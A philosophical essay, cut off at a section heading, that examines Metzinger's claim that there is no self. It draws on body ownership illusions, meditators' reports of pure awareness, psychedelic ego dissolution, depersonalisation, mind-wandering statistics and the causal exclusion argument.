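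These cases differ in what a person takes herself to be at a given moment, for which Metzinger introduced the term "unit of identification". For most people this is usually a body they control. In a bodiless dream it may be a point in space, and some experienced meditators say they identify with awareness itself. Metzinger proposes that a single brain mechanism produces the feeling of "I am this" in all these cases, and that it selects whatever is most constant in experience.

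This would help explain why people normally identify with their bodies, since signals from the body never stop while they are awake. But constancy can't be the whole explanation, because someone with a permanent ringing in her ears doesn't take herself to be the ringing. Ehrsson's participants also came to feel they were in a place where they had never been and where they could see no body. The term is useful for describing what people identify with, but it doesn't explain what it is to identify with something. The example of the chair showed the same gap in the original theory.

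### The body as something one lives through

Shaun Gallagher and the philosopher Dorothée Legrand criticised *Being No One* in a 2005 journal symposium. They draw on a familiar distinction in phenomenology between the body as an object and the body as one lives it. When I reach for a cup, I attend to the cup. I reach with my arm, so I don't experience it as a second object in the scene. If I stop and look at my arm, it becomes an object with a size and a colour, but I am then using my eyes and neck the way I was using my arm.

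Limanowski (2014), in *What can body ownership illusions tell us about minimal phenomenal selfhood?*, suggests that the illusions may alter only the body as an object, because they direct people's attention to how their bodies look and where they are. In William James's terms, they may change the "Me" but not the "I", and nobody in these experiments had the illusion of being somebody else. Limanowski notes that people take the illusions calmly. He suspects that the brain resolves the conflict between sight and touch at a low level, so it can revise its estimate of where the body is without changing its deeper assumptions about whose body it is.

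I think Limanowski is right about what the experiments changed. Ehrsson's participants still breathed, moved their eyes and flinched with their own bodies, and they answered his questions as themselves. But the distinction doesn't refute Metzinger. He can reply that the sense of acting through a body is another part of the self-model and can also be wrong, as when someone feels a missing arm move.

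Bodiless dreams test only one version of the embodied view, the claim that everyone always *experiences* the world through a body. A single reliable report of such a dream would refute that claim. Bodiless dreams are no objection to the claim that nobody could have experiences without a living body, because every dreamer has one. This second claim is about what makes experience possible, and Metzinger can accept it for human beings.

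### From an altered experience to what exists

In a well-known visual illusion, two lines of the same length look different because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. The lines exist, but people misjudge their length. In another illusion, three black discs with wedges cut out of them make people see the edges of a white triangle that nobody has drawn. Psychologists can manipulate both experiences, by turning the arrowheads round or rotating the discs, so we can't tell whether the thing someone sees exists from the fact that the experience can be manipulated, and have to check the page instead.

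In the bodily illusions, experimenters could compare where people felt they were with where their bodies actually were. People misplaced their left hands by 23 millimetres relative to the hands' real positions. Ehrsson's participants felt that they were behind themselves, but they were in a chair two metres further forward. Calling these experiences mistaken assumes that the person having them is really somewhere. Metzinger can accept this, since he believes in organisms. But it means that the experiments fit Taylor's view that the self is a self-representing animal at least as well as they fit the view that there is no self.

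The experiments do support one step of Metzinger's argument, the claim that people would feel as they do even if they had no selves. They make this more plausible for the feelings of owning a body and being in a certain place, because a conflict between the senses can change both on its own. They give the claim little support for the feeling of being someone at all, which none of the experiments removed.

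The data hardly affect Zahavi's realism about the self. Whether a participant felt that she was in her chair or behind it, the experience was still present to her as it was to nobody else. The data don't undermine Swinburne's and Hasker's arguments for a soul either, since those arguments don't depend on where people feel they are. Belief in souls is harder to defend when it rests on people seeming to leave their bodies. Electrical stimulation of a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet can cause similar experiences, and damage there is common in patients who have them. A soul might still exist, but these experiences are poor evidence that one has left the body.

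The data are most awkward for realists who identify the self with whatever occupies the centre of experience. Bayne, who takes the self to be a virtual centre of experience, can accept that it moved when Ehrsson's participants felt that they were behind their bodies, since a virtual thing may be wherever it is experienced as being. Heautoscopy is harder for him because, if a patient really does experience himself as being in two places at once, his experience has two centres. Bayne would then have to say either that one man briefly has two selves or that he has none. The patient may only be switching quickly between the two places, in which case he would need only one self, but it would move back and forth between them while the man stayed where he was.

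## Whether there are conscious states without any self

Even a patient who feels that he is in two places at once feels like someone. If other people have had experiences in which they didn't feel like anyone, Zahavi is wrong that every experience contains a thin self. Such experiences would also support Metzinger's view that the brain produces the feeling of being someone in addition to consciousness, which implies that consciousness should be possible without that feeling.

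Conscious states without any sense of self would prove nothing about whether souls exist. A person can have a spleen without ever experiencing it, and a soul could likewise go on existing through an hour in which the person had no sense of being anyone. In *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, Day and Zahavi (2026) therefore ask only whether a drug can remove every sense of self, and set aside whether it can dissolve whatever has the experiences.

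### Pure awareness in meditation

Metzinger calls the simplest form of conscious experience "minimal phenomenal experience". His working hypothesis is that it involves no sense of time or place, no feeling of doing anything, no awareness of one's life story and no first-person point of view. It would therefore lack even minimal phenomenal selfhood, the bare sense of being here now. He looks for it in meditation because meditators have long described a "pure awareness" in which they are wide awake and aware of being aware, and sometimes aware of nothing else.

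Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, describe an online survey they ran in five languages from January to April 2020. They asked meditators to pick one experience of pure awareness and answer 92 questions about it, each by moving a slider between 0 and 100. Of the 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. The participants were of 57 nationalities, though more than half were German. About three quarters meditated regularly.

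The researchers used factor analysis, which groups together questions that people tend to answer in similar or opposite ways. They settled on twelve groups and named one "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness". It included questions about whether the experience was a void, whether the boundary between self and surroundings had dissolved, and whether a "pure knowing" had seemed to know only itself "while you had nothing to do with it". People who agreed with these descriptions tended to give low ratings when asked, "Was there a sense of self?" Gamma and Metzinger conclude that there is now evidence for non-egoic self-awareness, meaning awareness that is aware of itself without seeming to belong to anyone.

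A correlation gives only limited support for that conclusion. People who reported more emptiness tended to report less of a sense of self, but this could be true even if everybody reported some sense of self. The link was also fairly weak. The question about a sense of self had a loading of −0.37, where the cut-off for belonging to a group was 0.3, and all twelve factors together accounted for only 44 per cent of the variation in the answers. Another group, "Wakeful Presence", consisted largely of questions about experiencing "here" and "now" and being in the present moment. Participants who rated those questions highly seem to have had something very like minimal phenomenal selfhood during their experience of pure awareness.

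The written descriptions are more striking. Participants submitted 841 usable ones, and Metzinger published more than 500 in *The Elephant and the Blind*. *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (Sandved-Smith, 2025) quotes a participant who wrote that the "previous 'I' as experiencer, chooser, thinker did not exist". The experience still had a visual centre, but only "because that's where light met the eyes". Another participant felt like a guard dog and wrote, "I am in consciousness but I am not doing anything except perceiving". The first description is a good candidate for an experience without a self, but the second sounds more like a description of being very alert.

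It is hard to know how much of this comes from the experience and how much from what people had read or heard. Vipassana and Zen, the two techniques that participants practised most, both come from Buddhism, which teaches that there is no self. Metzinger raised this problem before he ran the survey, asking in a 2018 interview (Metzinger et al.) whether a meditator would ever have used the word "emptiness" without twenty-five centuries of Buddhist philosophy. He later asked the survey's participants whether "an emptiness that has awoken to itself" described their experience well.

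Lang, Schramke and Knoll (2026) published *Meditation and Self-Awareness* in an issue of the *Zeitschrift für Theologie und Philosophie* about Metzinger's work. According to the abstract, they side with him against the thesis that every conscious state includes awareness of an "I". They think meditation can supply evidence against this thesis, so long as it is secular and unintentional, and they distinguish it from hallucination, suggestion and trance.

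The restriction makes sense, because someone who slips into such a state unintentionally, with no doctrine to shape her expectations, has less reason to describe it as selfless. She would still have to describe it afterwards in words she had learned somewhere. Lang and colleagues also argue against a view that isn't quite Zahavi's. He doesn't think that a woman looking at an oak is aware of an "I" as well as the oak, so he could agree with them and still hold that there is a thin self.

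### Losing the self on drugs

People sometimes lose their sense of self in psychosis too, but nobody can predict when. Millière (2017), in *Looking for the Self*, points out that psychedelic drugs let researchers study this loss in healthy people. It is usually called "ego dissolution", and it becomes more likely at higher doses, according to the review *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects*.

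In *Self unbound*, Letheby and Gerrans (2017) argue that the brain normally uses its self-model to bind information from many processes, and that ego dissolution happens when this binding fails. This is a reasonable account of what the self-model does. They also conclude that the self does not exist, but that conclusion depends on their separate argument that nothing in the organism fits the model's description. The drug experience can't establish it, because ceasing to feel like a self no more proves that there isn't one than feeling like a self proves that there is. Either inference commits what Metzinger calls the phenomenological fallacy.

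Letheby (2020), in *Being for no-one*, defends the more modest claim that some drug experiences are conscious but include no self-consciousness of any kind. His best evidence comes from 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful, fast-acting psychedelic. The journalist Michael Pollan took it and wrote that his "I" was "blasted to a confetti cloud". He had the thought that this might be death, "though there was no longer a thinker to have it".

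Millière distinguishes six kinds of self-consciousness, which include thinking about oneself, being aware of where one is, and feeling that one's body or thoughts are one's own. In 2020 he used 19 reports about 5-MeO-DMT to argue that a person on the drug can lose all six at once. People can also lose some kinds without others. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2018) reviewed evidence that the sense of one's own life story and the sense of one's body can be lost separately. Two people who both say "my self disappeared" may therefore have lost different things.

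Day and Zahavi thought that Letheby and Millière had relied on too few reports, so they read nearly all of those on Erowid, an online archive of drug experiences. They analysed 411, of which 223 described some loss or disruption of the sense of self. In 16 per cent of the reports, people lost track of where or when they were. In 9 per cent, they no longer felt that they owned or controlled their bodies. But in 13 per cent of the reports, people felt more like themselves than usual, and one wrote of "swimming in an ocean of myself".

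The important cases are the 69 reports, 17 per cent of the total, that described extreme ego dissolution. Day and Zahavi think a bare first-personal awareness survived even in these. In their view, the person had lost all sense of who she was, including any awareness of her name, body, memories and place in the world, but the experience was still present to her as it was to nobody else. They compare this state to waking up in a dark room with complete amnesia, unable to move.

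They have a good argument for not taking the reports literally. People who write about drugs don't use "ego" and "self" as philosophers do. Pollan, for example, said that by "ego" he meant "that inner neurotic who insists on running the mental show". A person can lose an ego in that sense and still feel like someone. Many of the writers also said that they couldn't describe the experience or could hardly remember it.

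Day and Zahavi's argument from emotion is weaker. Pollan was terrified, and they find it difficult to see how he could have been unless the experience mattered to someone. Fear does need something that is afraid, but Pollan the organism meets that need. His terror doesn't settle whether fear must also include a *sense* of being someone, which is the point in dispute.

One writer used "I (?)" when describing the height of the experience and "I(!)" when describing the world beginning to come back. Millière takes people's reluctance to say "I" as a sign that there was no self for the word to refer to. Day and Zahavi think such people were still aware of themselves but couldn't work out who they were. The writer's pronouns fit both explanations, so they don't settle the question either.

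The count of 69 reports doesn't support one side over the other. Day and Zahavi first collected these reports as possible descriptions of total selflessness, then classified them as "radically minimal self-consciousness". Letheby could accept every number in their table and still classify the reports as possible descriptions of total selflessness.

Letheby also replies to the claim that some for-me-ness must have remained. If for-me-ness is a felt awareness of oneself, he thinks these experiences show that it can disappear. If it is something less than that, he argues, its defenders have in effect conceded that a conscious state can lack self-consciousness altogether. Millière has since moved closer to Zahavi. According to Day and Zahavi, he now accepts that all conscious states have for-me-ness but prefers not to call it self-consciousness, which makes his disagreement with Zahavi mostly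 about a word. Letheby, however, disagrees with Zahavi about the experience itself. He grants that Pollan is better placed than anyone else to report what happened to him, but denies that this is because the experience was *given* to Pollan in a special way.

### Depersonalisation and inserted thoughts

People with depersonalisation feel cut off from their own thoughts, feelings or bodies, and may say that they feel unreal. Metzinger said in 2018 that the self plausibly dissolves completely in serious cases. *Being for no-one* describes how Billon and Kriegel defend the thin self. They allow that some of the pathological states in this debate may lack a self entirely, but deny that those states are conscious.

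This defence is hard to sustain for a woman who complains about how unreal everything feels, since she is presumably conscious of something. If she also convinced us that she had no sense of self, Billon and Kriegel would have to say that the selfless part of her mind was unconscious and that she was complaining about its effects. That is possible, but they need independent evidence that the state was unconscious. Otherwise they could dismiss any counterexample in the same way.

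The inserted thoughts that some people with schizophrenia report are weaker evidence for selfless experience than the drug experiences are. As Zahavi objects to Metzinger, the patient still complains that the thoughts occur in *her* mind. Even Letheby agrees that inserted thoughts, like many other experiences, still seem first-personal, and he thinks the drug experiences are unusual because they lack this quality.

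Zahavi's criticism extends to other disorders. When a patient says "I don't exist", her experience has gone badly wrong, but she is using ordinary words for a state that hardly anyone else has been in. Metzinger can use her as a counterexample to the thin self only if he has a reason to think she has lost *all* sense of self and not just the familiar parts of it.

### How anyone could remember it

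Metzinger finds it puzzling that these reports all come from people who remember the experience. He thinks someone who reports a selfless state commits a "performative self-contradiction", because what she says conflicts with what must be true for her to say it. He asks why she has an "autobiographical memory of the episode" if she wasn't there, and how she knows how long the state lasted if it was timeless.

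Saying "she wasn't there" of someone who remembers the experience need not be a contradiction. It could mean that the organism was absent, or only that the experience included no sense of being someone. On Metzinger's account, the organism was there the whole time, and its brain could have stored what happened. Limanowski and Millière, who were interviewing him, suggested that a brain might store an experience that had no self in it and later recall it as something that happened to *me*. Similarly, a photographer can look at a picture she took of an empty street and truthfully say "I was there," although she isn't in it.

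Metzinger found this idea intriguing and went further, asking whether all experience begins without a self and becomes somebody's only when the brain forms a false memory a fraction of a second later. It is hard to see how introspection could test this.

The suggestion about memory removes the contradiction but makes the reports less useful as evidence. If recall can add a self, then remembering an experience as mine doesn't show that it seemed mine at the time. Recall might also leave a self out, so an experience remembered as selfless may not have been. Gamma and Metzinger acknowledge that nobody has yet gathered evidence that brains store selfless states and recall them as autobiographical. In the interview, Metzinger thought it most likely that people don't remember complete dissolutions at all and report only "slightly incomplete" ones. If he is right, every report of total selflessness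 describes an experience that still included some sense of self.

People relying on memory also have to distinguish an experience with almost nothing in it from no experience. One meditator in *The Elephant and the Blind*, whom Sandved-Smith quotes, described later episodes in which even pure consciousness stopped, leaving "the absence of all experience". The meditator thought these episodes differed from pure awareness, and perhaps they did, but the two would leave very similar gaps in a person's memory.

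Metzinger thinks that examining the state while it is happening, though preferable, won't work either. Like Zahavi's critics, he compares this to opening a refrigerator door to check whether the light is on, which turns the light on. A meditator who wants to know whether any sense of self remains must turn her attention inwards, which takes effort. She then feels like someone who is directing her attention, so she finds more of a self than there was before she looked.

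Metzinger and colleagues' interview therefore contains a correction to his work with Blanke. He said he had been wrong to assume that people's experience must either have the property of minimal phenomenal selfhood or lack it. It might be indeterminate, which he defined as "neither-nor". With F(a) for "person a has minimal phenomenal selfhood", this comes out as

¬(F(a) ∨ ¬F(a))

He insisted that this is not a contradiction, but in classical logic it is, because the formula is equivalent to ¬F(a) ∧ F(a). He would do better to say that it is neither *determinately* true nor *determinately* false that she has it, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. He also suggested, more plausibly, that there is a fact about whether she has minimal phenomenal selfhood, which scientists may one day discover but which she can never confirm by introspection.

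On either suggestion, introspection can't settle whether minimal selfhood is present. This counts against his own survey, because it consists of introspective reports. Gamma and Metzinger partly admit this. They call a participant's claim to have had a selfless experience methodologically "highly dubious", yet in the same article they treat such claims as evidence that non-egoic awareness exists.

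### What the brain might be doing

A theory of how the brain produces pure awareness might help where introspection can't. In the discussion paper *Minimal Phenomenal Experience*, Metzinger starts from the brainstem system that keeps the cortex awake. The brain has to regulate this system's signal, which requires a model of the signal's cause. He proposes that pure awareness is the content of that model. Meditators call the experience empty, but on this hypothesis it represents how awake the organism is.

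Being awake is a state of the organism, so pure awareness would still represent the organism in which it occurs. But it could do so without a sense of self, just as the man who saw a shabby stranger in a shop window was representing himself without knowing it.

Charlotte Gauvry raises a harder case in the same journal issue as Lang and colleagues. In a hemispherotomy, usually a treatment for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect one half of the brain from the other and from the body but leave it alive in the skull. In her abstract in *Current Challenges in Modeling Minimal Phenomenal Experiences (MPE)*, Gauvry (2026) presents the isolated hemisphere as a borderline candidate for minimal consciousness and argues that it calls into question whether Metzinger's model applies universally. She sees the problem as mainly one of knowledge. An isolated hemisphere can't speak, press a button or fill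 in a questionnaire, so it can't report whether it experiences anything, let alone whether it has a sense of being someone. She adds that this matters ethically, since anything that can feel may deserve moral consideration.

Metzinger replied to these critics in the same issue to give, according to his abstract, a deeper understanding of minimal phenomenal experience. His earlier work gives him a partial answer to Gauvry. He restricted his hypothesis about arousal to neurotypical human beings, and he allowed that there might be several simple kinds of consciousness, for example in patients coming out of a coma. An isolated hemisphere might have one of these rather than pure awareness. But he also hopes to find features that all conscious experiences share, so he can't leave the hemisphere out just because it is inconvenient.

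Sandved-Smith has tried to describe pure awareness mathematically, using the free-energy principle. An agent in such a model ordinarily infers the causes of its sensory input. Sandved-Smith's agent also monitors the settings of its own model, such as how much it relies on its senses, and, at a further level, how clearly it is monitoring them. When the agent gives all its weight to this last level, it is aware of little except its own awareness.

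Sandved-Smith treats the feeling of being an "I" as a stopgap. The agent's settings keep changing in ways it can't predict, which produces errors. It accounts for these errors by assuming a cause inside itself, without knowing how that cause works, and he suggests that people experience this assumed cause as their first-person perspective. An agent that learned to predict its own processing wouldn't have the errors and could drop the assumption. This might explain why, as Metzinger had suggested much earlier, someone with a fully opaque self-model would no longer feel like someone.

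But Sandved-Smith also accepts that no agent can model itself completely, because every improvement in its self-knowledge changes what there is to know. Some errors should therefore always remain, and with them some use for an "I". He could reply that small errors don't matter, but then he would have to say how small they need to be.

The model's fit with the reports is also not strong evidence for it, because he chose many of its settings to match what meditators say. The feeling of effortlessness supports the model a little more, because he measures mental effort by how far the agent's choice of mental actions departs from its habits, and the settings he had already chosen bring this close to zero. His article describes how to build a simulation but leaves the results to later work. He also makes some predictions that researchers could test with a brain scanner, such as that the brain uses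 less energy during pure awareness.

Even if these predictions came true, Zahavi could welcome the model, because its agent is aware of its own awareness, and he thinks this is the most basic form of self-consciousness. Day and Zahavi distinguish awareness of a self from consciousness's acquaintance with itself, which they call "non-egological", and they claim only that this acquaintance is always present. Gamma and Metzinger's "non-egoic self-awareness" sounds very much like this acquaintance, yet they present it as awareness without a first-person perspective. I suspect the two sides are often describing the same experience. They disagree about whether awareness of nothing but itself thereby belongs to someone in a way that person could feel.

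### What would count as evidence

Day and Zahavi say that a single report that unequivocally described total selflessness would disprove the view that all consciousness involves self-consciousness. Later they say that if this view is correct, it holds a priori, and the idea of finding exceptions is misguided. These claims conflict. If for-me-ness is part of what they mean by "conscious", no report could count against the view, and their 411 reports don't support it.

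To make the thin self testable, its defenders would have to say what it does apart from making a state conscious. They could start with Zahavi and Kriegel's idea that it explains why people can report their experiences immediately. If a woman was conscious of a knock at the door by every other measure, but had to work out from her own behaviour that she was hearing anything, that would be evidence of an experience that wasn't given to her first-personally. Zahavi's view would gain some support if researchers looked hard for such cases among patients, meditators and drug users and never found one.

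Metzinger's hypothesis is easier to test because minimal phenomenal selfhood has a definite content, the sense of being here now. Researchers could look for the brain activity that accompanies this sense in waking life and in dreams, then check whether it continues when experienced meditators report pure awareness. They could also ask the meditators soon afterwards what they meant by "no self", which Day and Zahavi couldn't do with anonymous writers. If the activity disappeared during pure awareness while other signs of consciousness remained, that would be good evidence that people can be conscious without minimal selfhood. If it continued every time, the meditators had probably overlooked a faint sense of self, and Metzinger would need another example of a selfless state.

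## Whether a self controls thought and action

A self might affect what people do even if nobody can find it by introspection. If there were good evidence of a causally autonomous self, with powers beyond those of the organism's processes, Metzinger could no longer say that nothing requires us to believe in selves.

In the *Précis*, Metzinger writes that the self-model "exerts an important causal influence", making an organism's behaviour more flexible and better integrated. An organism that represents certain movements as its own can also learn which events it has caused. He thinks the self-model thereby helps turn a system that merely behaves into an agent.

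Metzinger denies that a self, over and above the brain's use of a self-model, controls any thought or action. An aircraft's autopilot can hold a course by using a model of the aircraft, and nobody supposes that it contains a tiny pilot. His denial needs a separate argument, because a brain could use a self-model while a soul also made some of the decisions.

### Mental autonomy

In *The myth of cognitive agency*, Metzinger (2013) argues that most of the time people don't do their own thinking, though those who explain a knee jerk by nerves alone may still feel that they do. He suspects that philosophers have mistaken the hard, focused reasoning they do at work for typical thinking.

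A woman who adds up a bill in her head performs a mental action, because she has a conscious goal and can stop halfway through. If she later lies awake worrying about the bill, Metzinger would call this mental behaviour. It may be useful, but she didn't set out to do it and may be unable to stop.

Metzinger uses "mental autonomy" for the ability to control one's own attention, memory, planning and other mental functions. Its essential part is a veto: a person can suspend or stop whatever is going on in her conscious mind, and she knows that she can. She doesn't have to use the veto, and she can use it without working out reasons first, as when she breaks off a violent fantasy. Metzinger ascribes this ability to the person as a whole, so he doesn't deny that people sometimes control their thoughts.

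Metzinger points out that people could feel in control while controlling nothing. He attributes the experience of controlling one's own mind to the epistemic agent model, the part of the self-model that represents the organism as directing its own attention and thinking. Metzinger (2015) argues that a thought becomes part of what a *person* does, and not just something that happens in her brain, when the brain integrates it into this model. On his view, people can feel that they are someone without this model.

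### Losing one's place in a book

Suppose the nurse is reading a novel on her break. Her eyes keep moving down the page, but she is thinking about tomorrow's shift. Two pages later she notices that she hasn't taken anything in and goes back to the last sentence she remembers.

While the nurse was following the story, her epistemic agent model was active, and she experienced herself as someone who could slow down over a sentence or put the book away. Then the model collapsed. Metzinger calls this moment of transition a "self-representational blink". She didn't experience her attention leaving the page, which is why she has to search for the place where it left. He predicts that during the blink people should fail to notice signals about themselves, such as a sensation in the stomach. That would be hard to test, because an experimenter would have to detect a moment that the participant can't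 report.

During the daydream, the nurse identifies with the self she imagines on tomorrow's ward. Her brain keeps a rough model of her body and the room, so she doesn't drop the book. The thoughts still feel like hers, but she isn't directing them. According to Metzinger, she has no veto over them either, because she has forgotten that she could stop.

Whether the nurse lost an ability depends on what an ability is. A sleeping pianist can still play the piano in the sense that she still has the skill. *Spontaneous Cognition and Epistemic Agency in the Cognitive Niche* treats the control of attention and thought as dispositions, which people may have without experiencing them at the time. In that sense, the nurse was mentally autonomous throughout but wasn't exercising her control. Metzinger's definition of mental autonomy also requires her to know that she has this ability, so under it she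 loses her autonomy whenever she forgets that she has the ability.

Afterwards the nurse would naturally say, "I noticed I'd stopped reading, so I went back." But she can't have decided to notice, because she would have had to notice before she could decide. Metzinger suggests that an unconscious process may end a daydream, and that the self-model may then present this as the person's own achievement. Going back to the page is the best candidate in the episode for a mental action, because by then the nurse knows what has happened, has a goal, and might choose to go on daydreaming instead.

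Saying that the nurse first chose to choose doesn't help, because that choice would need another before it. In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger (2017) proposes that mind-wandering supplies a constant stream of possible thoughts, which compete until the brain takes one up and controls it. He compares people to sleepwalkers who occasionally wake and take charge of a body that is already moving. On this account, the thought of the neglected novel arises without anyone starting it, and the nurse then pursues it. Metzinger admits that this may explain how people begin to direct their thinking but not how they begin to direct their attention, and the nurse has to do both to get back to her book.

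### How often minds wander

Psychologists estimate how often people's minds wander by interrupting them at unpredictable moments. In *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) used an iPhone app that asked, "Are you thinking about something other than what you're currently doing?" They analysed answers from 2,250 adults with an average age of 34, about three quarters of whom lived in the United States. Participants answered yes in 46.9 per cent of the samples, and in at least 30 per cent during every activity except making love.

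Other researchers have found lower rates. In *Long-term dynamics of mind wandering*, 28 people answered 1,776 prompts. On average, they were concentrating on a task 62.4 per cent of the time, mind wandering from a task 17.5 per cent of the time, and mind wandering with no task to do 18.3 per cent of the time. *The brief mind wandering three-factor scale (BMW-3)* reports that people prompted six times a day for a week were off task at 33.6 per cent of the prompts.

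Estimates of how often people's minds wander depend on how researchers measure it. Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2013), in *How few and far between?*, found that people doing a laboratory task reported more mind-wandering when the prompts came further apart. In *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?*, Seli, Beaty and colleagues (2018) gave people a wider choice of answers about how engaged they were in what they were doing. Their estimates for daily life ranged from about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on how they interpreted the answers.

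None of these rates directly measures a loss of control. A cook planning a holiday while he peels potatoes is thinking about something other than what he is doing, but he may be planning it carefully and on purpose. Seli (2017) therefore distinguishes intentional from unintentional mind-wandering. *Effects of task context on EEG correlates of mind-wandering* measured the difference by asking participants what percentage of their mind-wandering had been deliberate, for example because they were bored and wanted to think about something else.

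Metzinger accepted in 2017 that a considerable number of episodes begin deliberately, but he thinks they typically turn into mental behaviour. He had earlier described a student in a dull lecture who nudges a pleasant fantasy in a new direction and then lets it run again. That is a believable description of daydreaming, but to support his estimate he would need to know how long people stay in control after a deliberate start. He can't learn this by asking them a single question about what they are thinking.

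Irving and Thompson (2018), in *The Philosophy of Mind-Wandering*, criticise defining mind-wandering by a lack of awareness and control. Metzinger's account shows the danger of doing so. He says that people can't stop their thoughts during an episode without ending it. If regaining control ends an episode by definition, then the lack of control during it also follows from the definition and is not a discovery. Irving and Thompson define mind-wandering as "unguided thinking". This definition can include a deliberate daydream, because someone can choose to let her thoughts drift and then not guide them.

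Metzinger concludes that people lack mental autonomy for about two thirds of their conscious lives, but his own figures don't support this. He assumes 960 waking minutes a day, with minds wandering for 40 per cent of them, or 384 minutes. He adds 86 minutes of dreaming in REM sleep and 161 minutes of conscious thought in other sleep, based on how often people report something when researchers wake them. The total is

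384 + 86 + 161 = 631 minutes

out of 1,207 conscious minutes, which is 52 per cent. He also says that people are autonomous for 40 per cent of the day, but that percentage includes the time when they aren't conscious at all. The estimate is very sensitive to the rate of waking mind-wandering. At 60 per cent, the top of the range that Seli and Beaty's team found, people would lack autonomy for 68 per cent of their conscious lives, and at 10 per cent they would lack it for only 28 per cent. Metzinger calls his estimate conservative because it leaves out illness and intoxication, but he doesn't say how much they would add.

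Even the highest of these figures wouldn't show that there is no autonomous self. If people controlled their thoughts for only an hour a day, a self might be responsible for that hour. The data are a problem for anyone who thinks a self is always in charge of thinking, as Descartes's followers might, but they don't show whether a self is responsible when people do control their thoughts.

### What the epistemic agent model does

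In 2017 Metzinger considered three possible roles for the self-model in control. The model might be a by-product with no effects, like the noise of an engine. It might be the component that makes control possible. Or control might begin without the model, which would appear at the end of the process and perhaps let the person use her veto. He wrote that the data available then were not enough to decide between these possibilities.

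Each possibility explains the nurse's return to her book differently. On the first, she would have gone back even without a sense of directing her attention. On the second, that sense is part of the mechanism that took her back. On the third, something unconscious began to turn her attention to the book, and the model then allowed her to continue or stop.

Metzinger suggests experiments that could help settle whether the epistemic agent model controls thought. If researchers blocked the model and nothing else, people's minds should start to wander. If they restored it, people should suddenly "come to". He cites an early study by Axelrod and colleagues, who made people's minds wander more by passing an electric current through part of the brain. But a current may disrupt attention without affecting the model first. It would be more informative if people lost the feeling of directing their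 thoughts but still returned to their task as quickly as before, because the model would then look like a by-product.

Metzinger also tries to explain why people feel that they start their actions from nothing and could have done otherwise. Because the causes of an act of control are mostly unconscious, its first conscious sign seems to have no cause. The brain explains this by representing an entity that can start things by itself. Adults reinforce the idea by telling small children "You could have refrained from doing this!" before the children are able to refrain. People don't remember those years, so they feel that they have always had this power.

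On this account, people would feel that they were autonomous selves even if they weren't. Metzinger says the same about the feeling of being a substance. He offers this account as a sketch of what someone who wanted to drop the concept of mental action altogether could say, but he doesn't commit himself to dropping it. The part about upbringing could be tested, because if he is right, people who grew up among adults who rarely talked to them in this way should have a weaker sense of starting things from nothing.

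### The exclusion argument

Metzinger needs more than an explanation of the feeling to show that no autonomous self controls anything. He could use an argument that philosophers associate with Jaegwon Kim. Let N be the complete state of the nurse's brain and body just before she returns to the sentence she remembers.

1. N is sufficient for her to go back.
2. A choice made by an autonomous self would be distinct from N.
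3. An event that has one sufficient cause has no further, distinct cause, unless it has two independent causes that would each have been enough, as when two fatal bullets hit a man at once.
4. Her going back isn't like that.
5. So no autonomous self caused her to go back.

Metzinger supports the first premise with the causal closure of the physical, the principle that every event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet had suggested that people might consciously veto actions that their brains had begun unconsciously, and some hoped that this would leave room for free will. Metzinger applies the principle to the veto as well, replying, "There is no free *won't*." He cites Filevich and colleagues, who found that earlier brain activity predicts people's decisions to hold back. However, predicting a decision better than chance does not establish a sufficient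 cause for it, so the premise depends mainly on the general success of physical explanations.

The argument doesn't threaten Strawson's self, which needn't do anything, or Zahavi's, which is a feature of experience. It doesn't refute Taylor either, because he identifies the self with the animal and so rejects the second premise. On his view, when the animal's brain moves her eyes back up the page, she is the one going back.

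### Extra powers or differences that matter

Strong emergentists deny the first premise. If conscious brains have new causal powers, then N, described in terms of neurons and particles, may leave open whether the nurse goes back. Hasker thinks that the soul's free choices settle such matters. That would make the self causally autonomous. But chance could also settle what N leaves open, as it seems to in radioactive decay, so a gap in the physical causes wouldn't be enough; the self would have to make one outcome more likely than the physical facts alone do.

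Other philosophers accept that N is sufficient but reject the third premise. They can draw on James Woodward's account of causation, on which, roughly, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. When smoke sets off an alarm, the exact arrangement of the smoke particles is sufficient, but so are countless other arrangements. Clearing the smoke would have kept the alarm quiet, so the smoke made the difference. Similarly, the nurse would still have gone back to her sentence if a few of her neurons had fired slightly differently, but she would have shut the book if she hadn't cared how the story ended. Her wish to know the ending is therefore a cause of what she did, even though it involves nothing beyond processes in her brain and body.

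A critic can object that the brain must be the only cause, since nobody could change the wish without changing her brain. But nobody can clear smoke without moving particles, either. If that meant that smoke never caused anything, neurons wouldn't cause anything, since they consist of atoms. Metzinger couldn't accept the critic's reasoning, because he would also have to deny that the self-model has any causal influence. He could say that the self-model is a pattern of neural activity and so doesn't compete with it as a cause, but then Taylor can say the same about the self and the organism.

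On Woodward's account, the nurse's control is real, and she has as much agency as Taylor and Ganeri want. Hasker wants an agent with powers beyond those of the organism's own processes, which she is not. Metzinger can accept the kind of agent Woodward describes. He already ascribes the veto to the whole person, and when he denies that a self controls her thoughts, he means a self with the further powers Hasker wants.

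Experiments on the epistemic agent model can't decide between an agent and an autonomous self. If blocking the model stopped people returning to their books, that would show that the model makes a difference, but Hasker could say that the soul needs the model as a driver needs a steering wheel. To separate the two answers, researchers would have to compare what brains do with what physical laws predict. Let R be the nurse's return to her book and C a choice by her self. If everything relevant is already in N, then

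Pr(R | N, C) = Pr(R | N)

so that adding the choice doesn't change the probability. Nobody can observe C separately. But if strong emergentists are right, laws that scientists have worked out from neurons outside conscious brains should give the wrong probability for R in at least some cases, and the errors should follow what people choose.

Nobody can measure a whole human brain precisely enough to look for such errors. The neurons that physiologists have studied closely behave as expected from ordinary electrochemistry, which is a good reason to doubt that the errors exist. If researchers did find them, they would have evidence of a new causal power in conscious brains, but they would still need to show that it belonged to a self and not to some large-scale brain activity that nobody had understood.

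## Whether to drop the word "self" or redefine it

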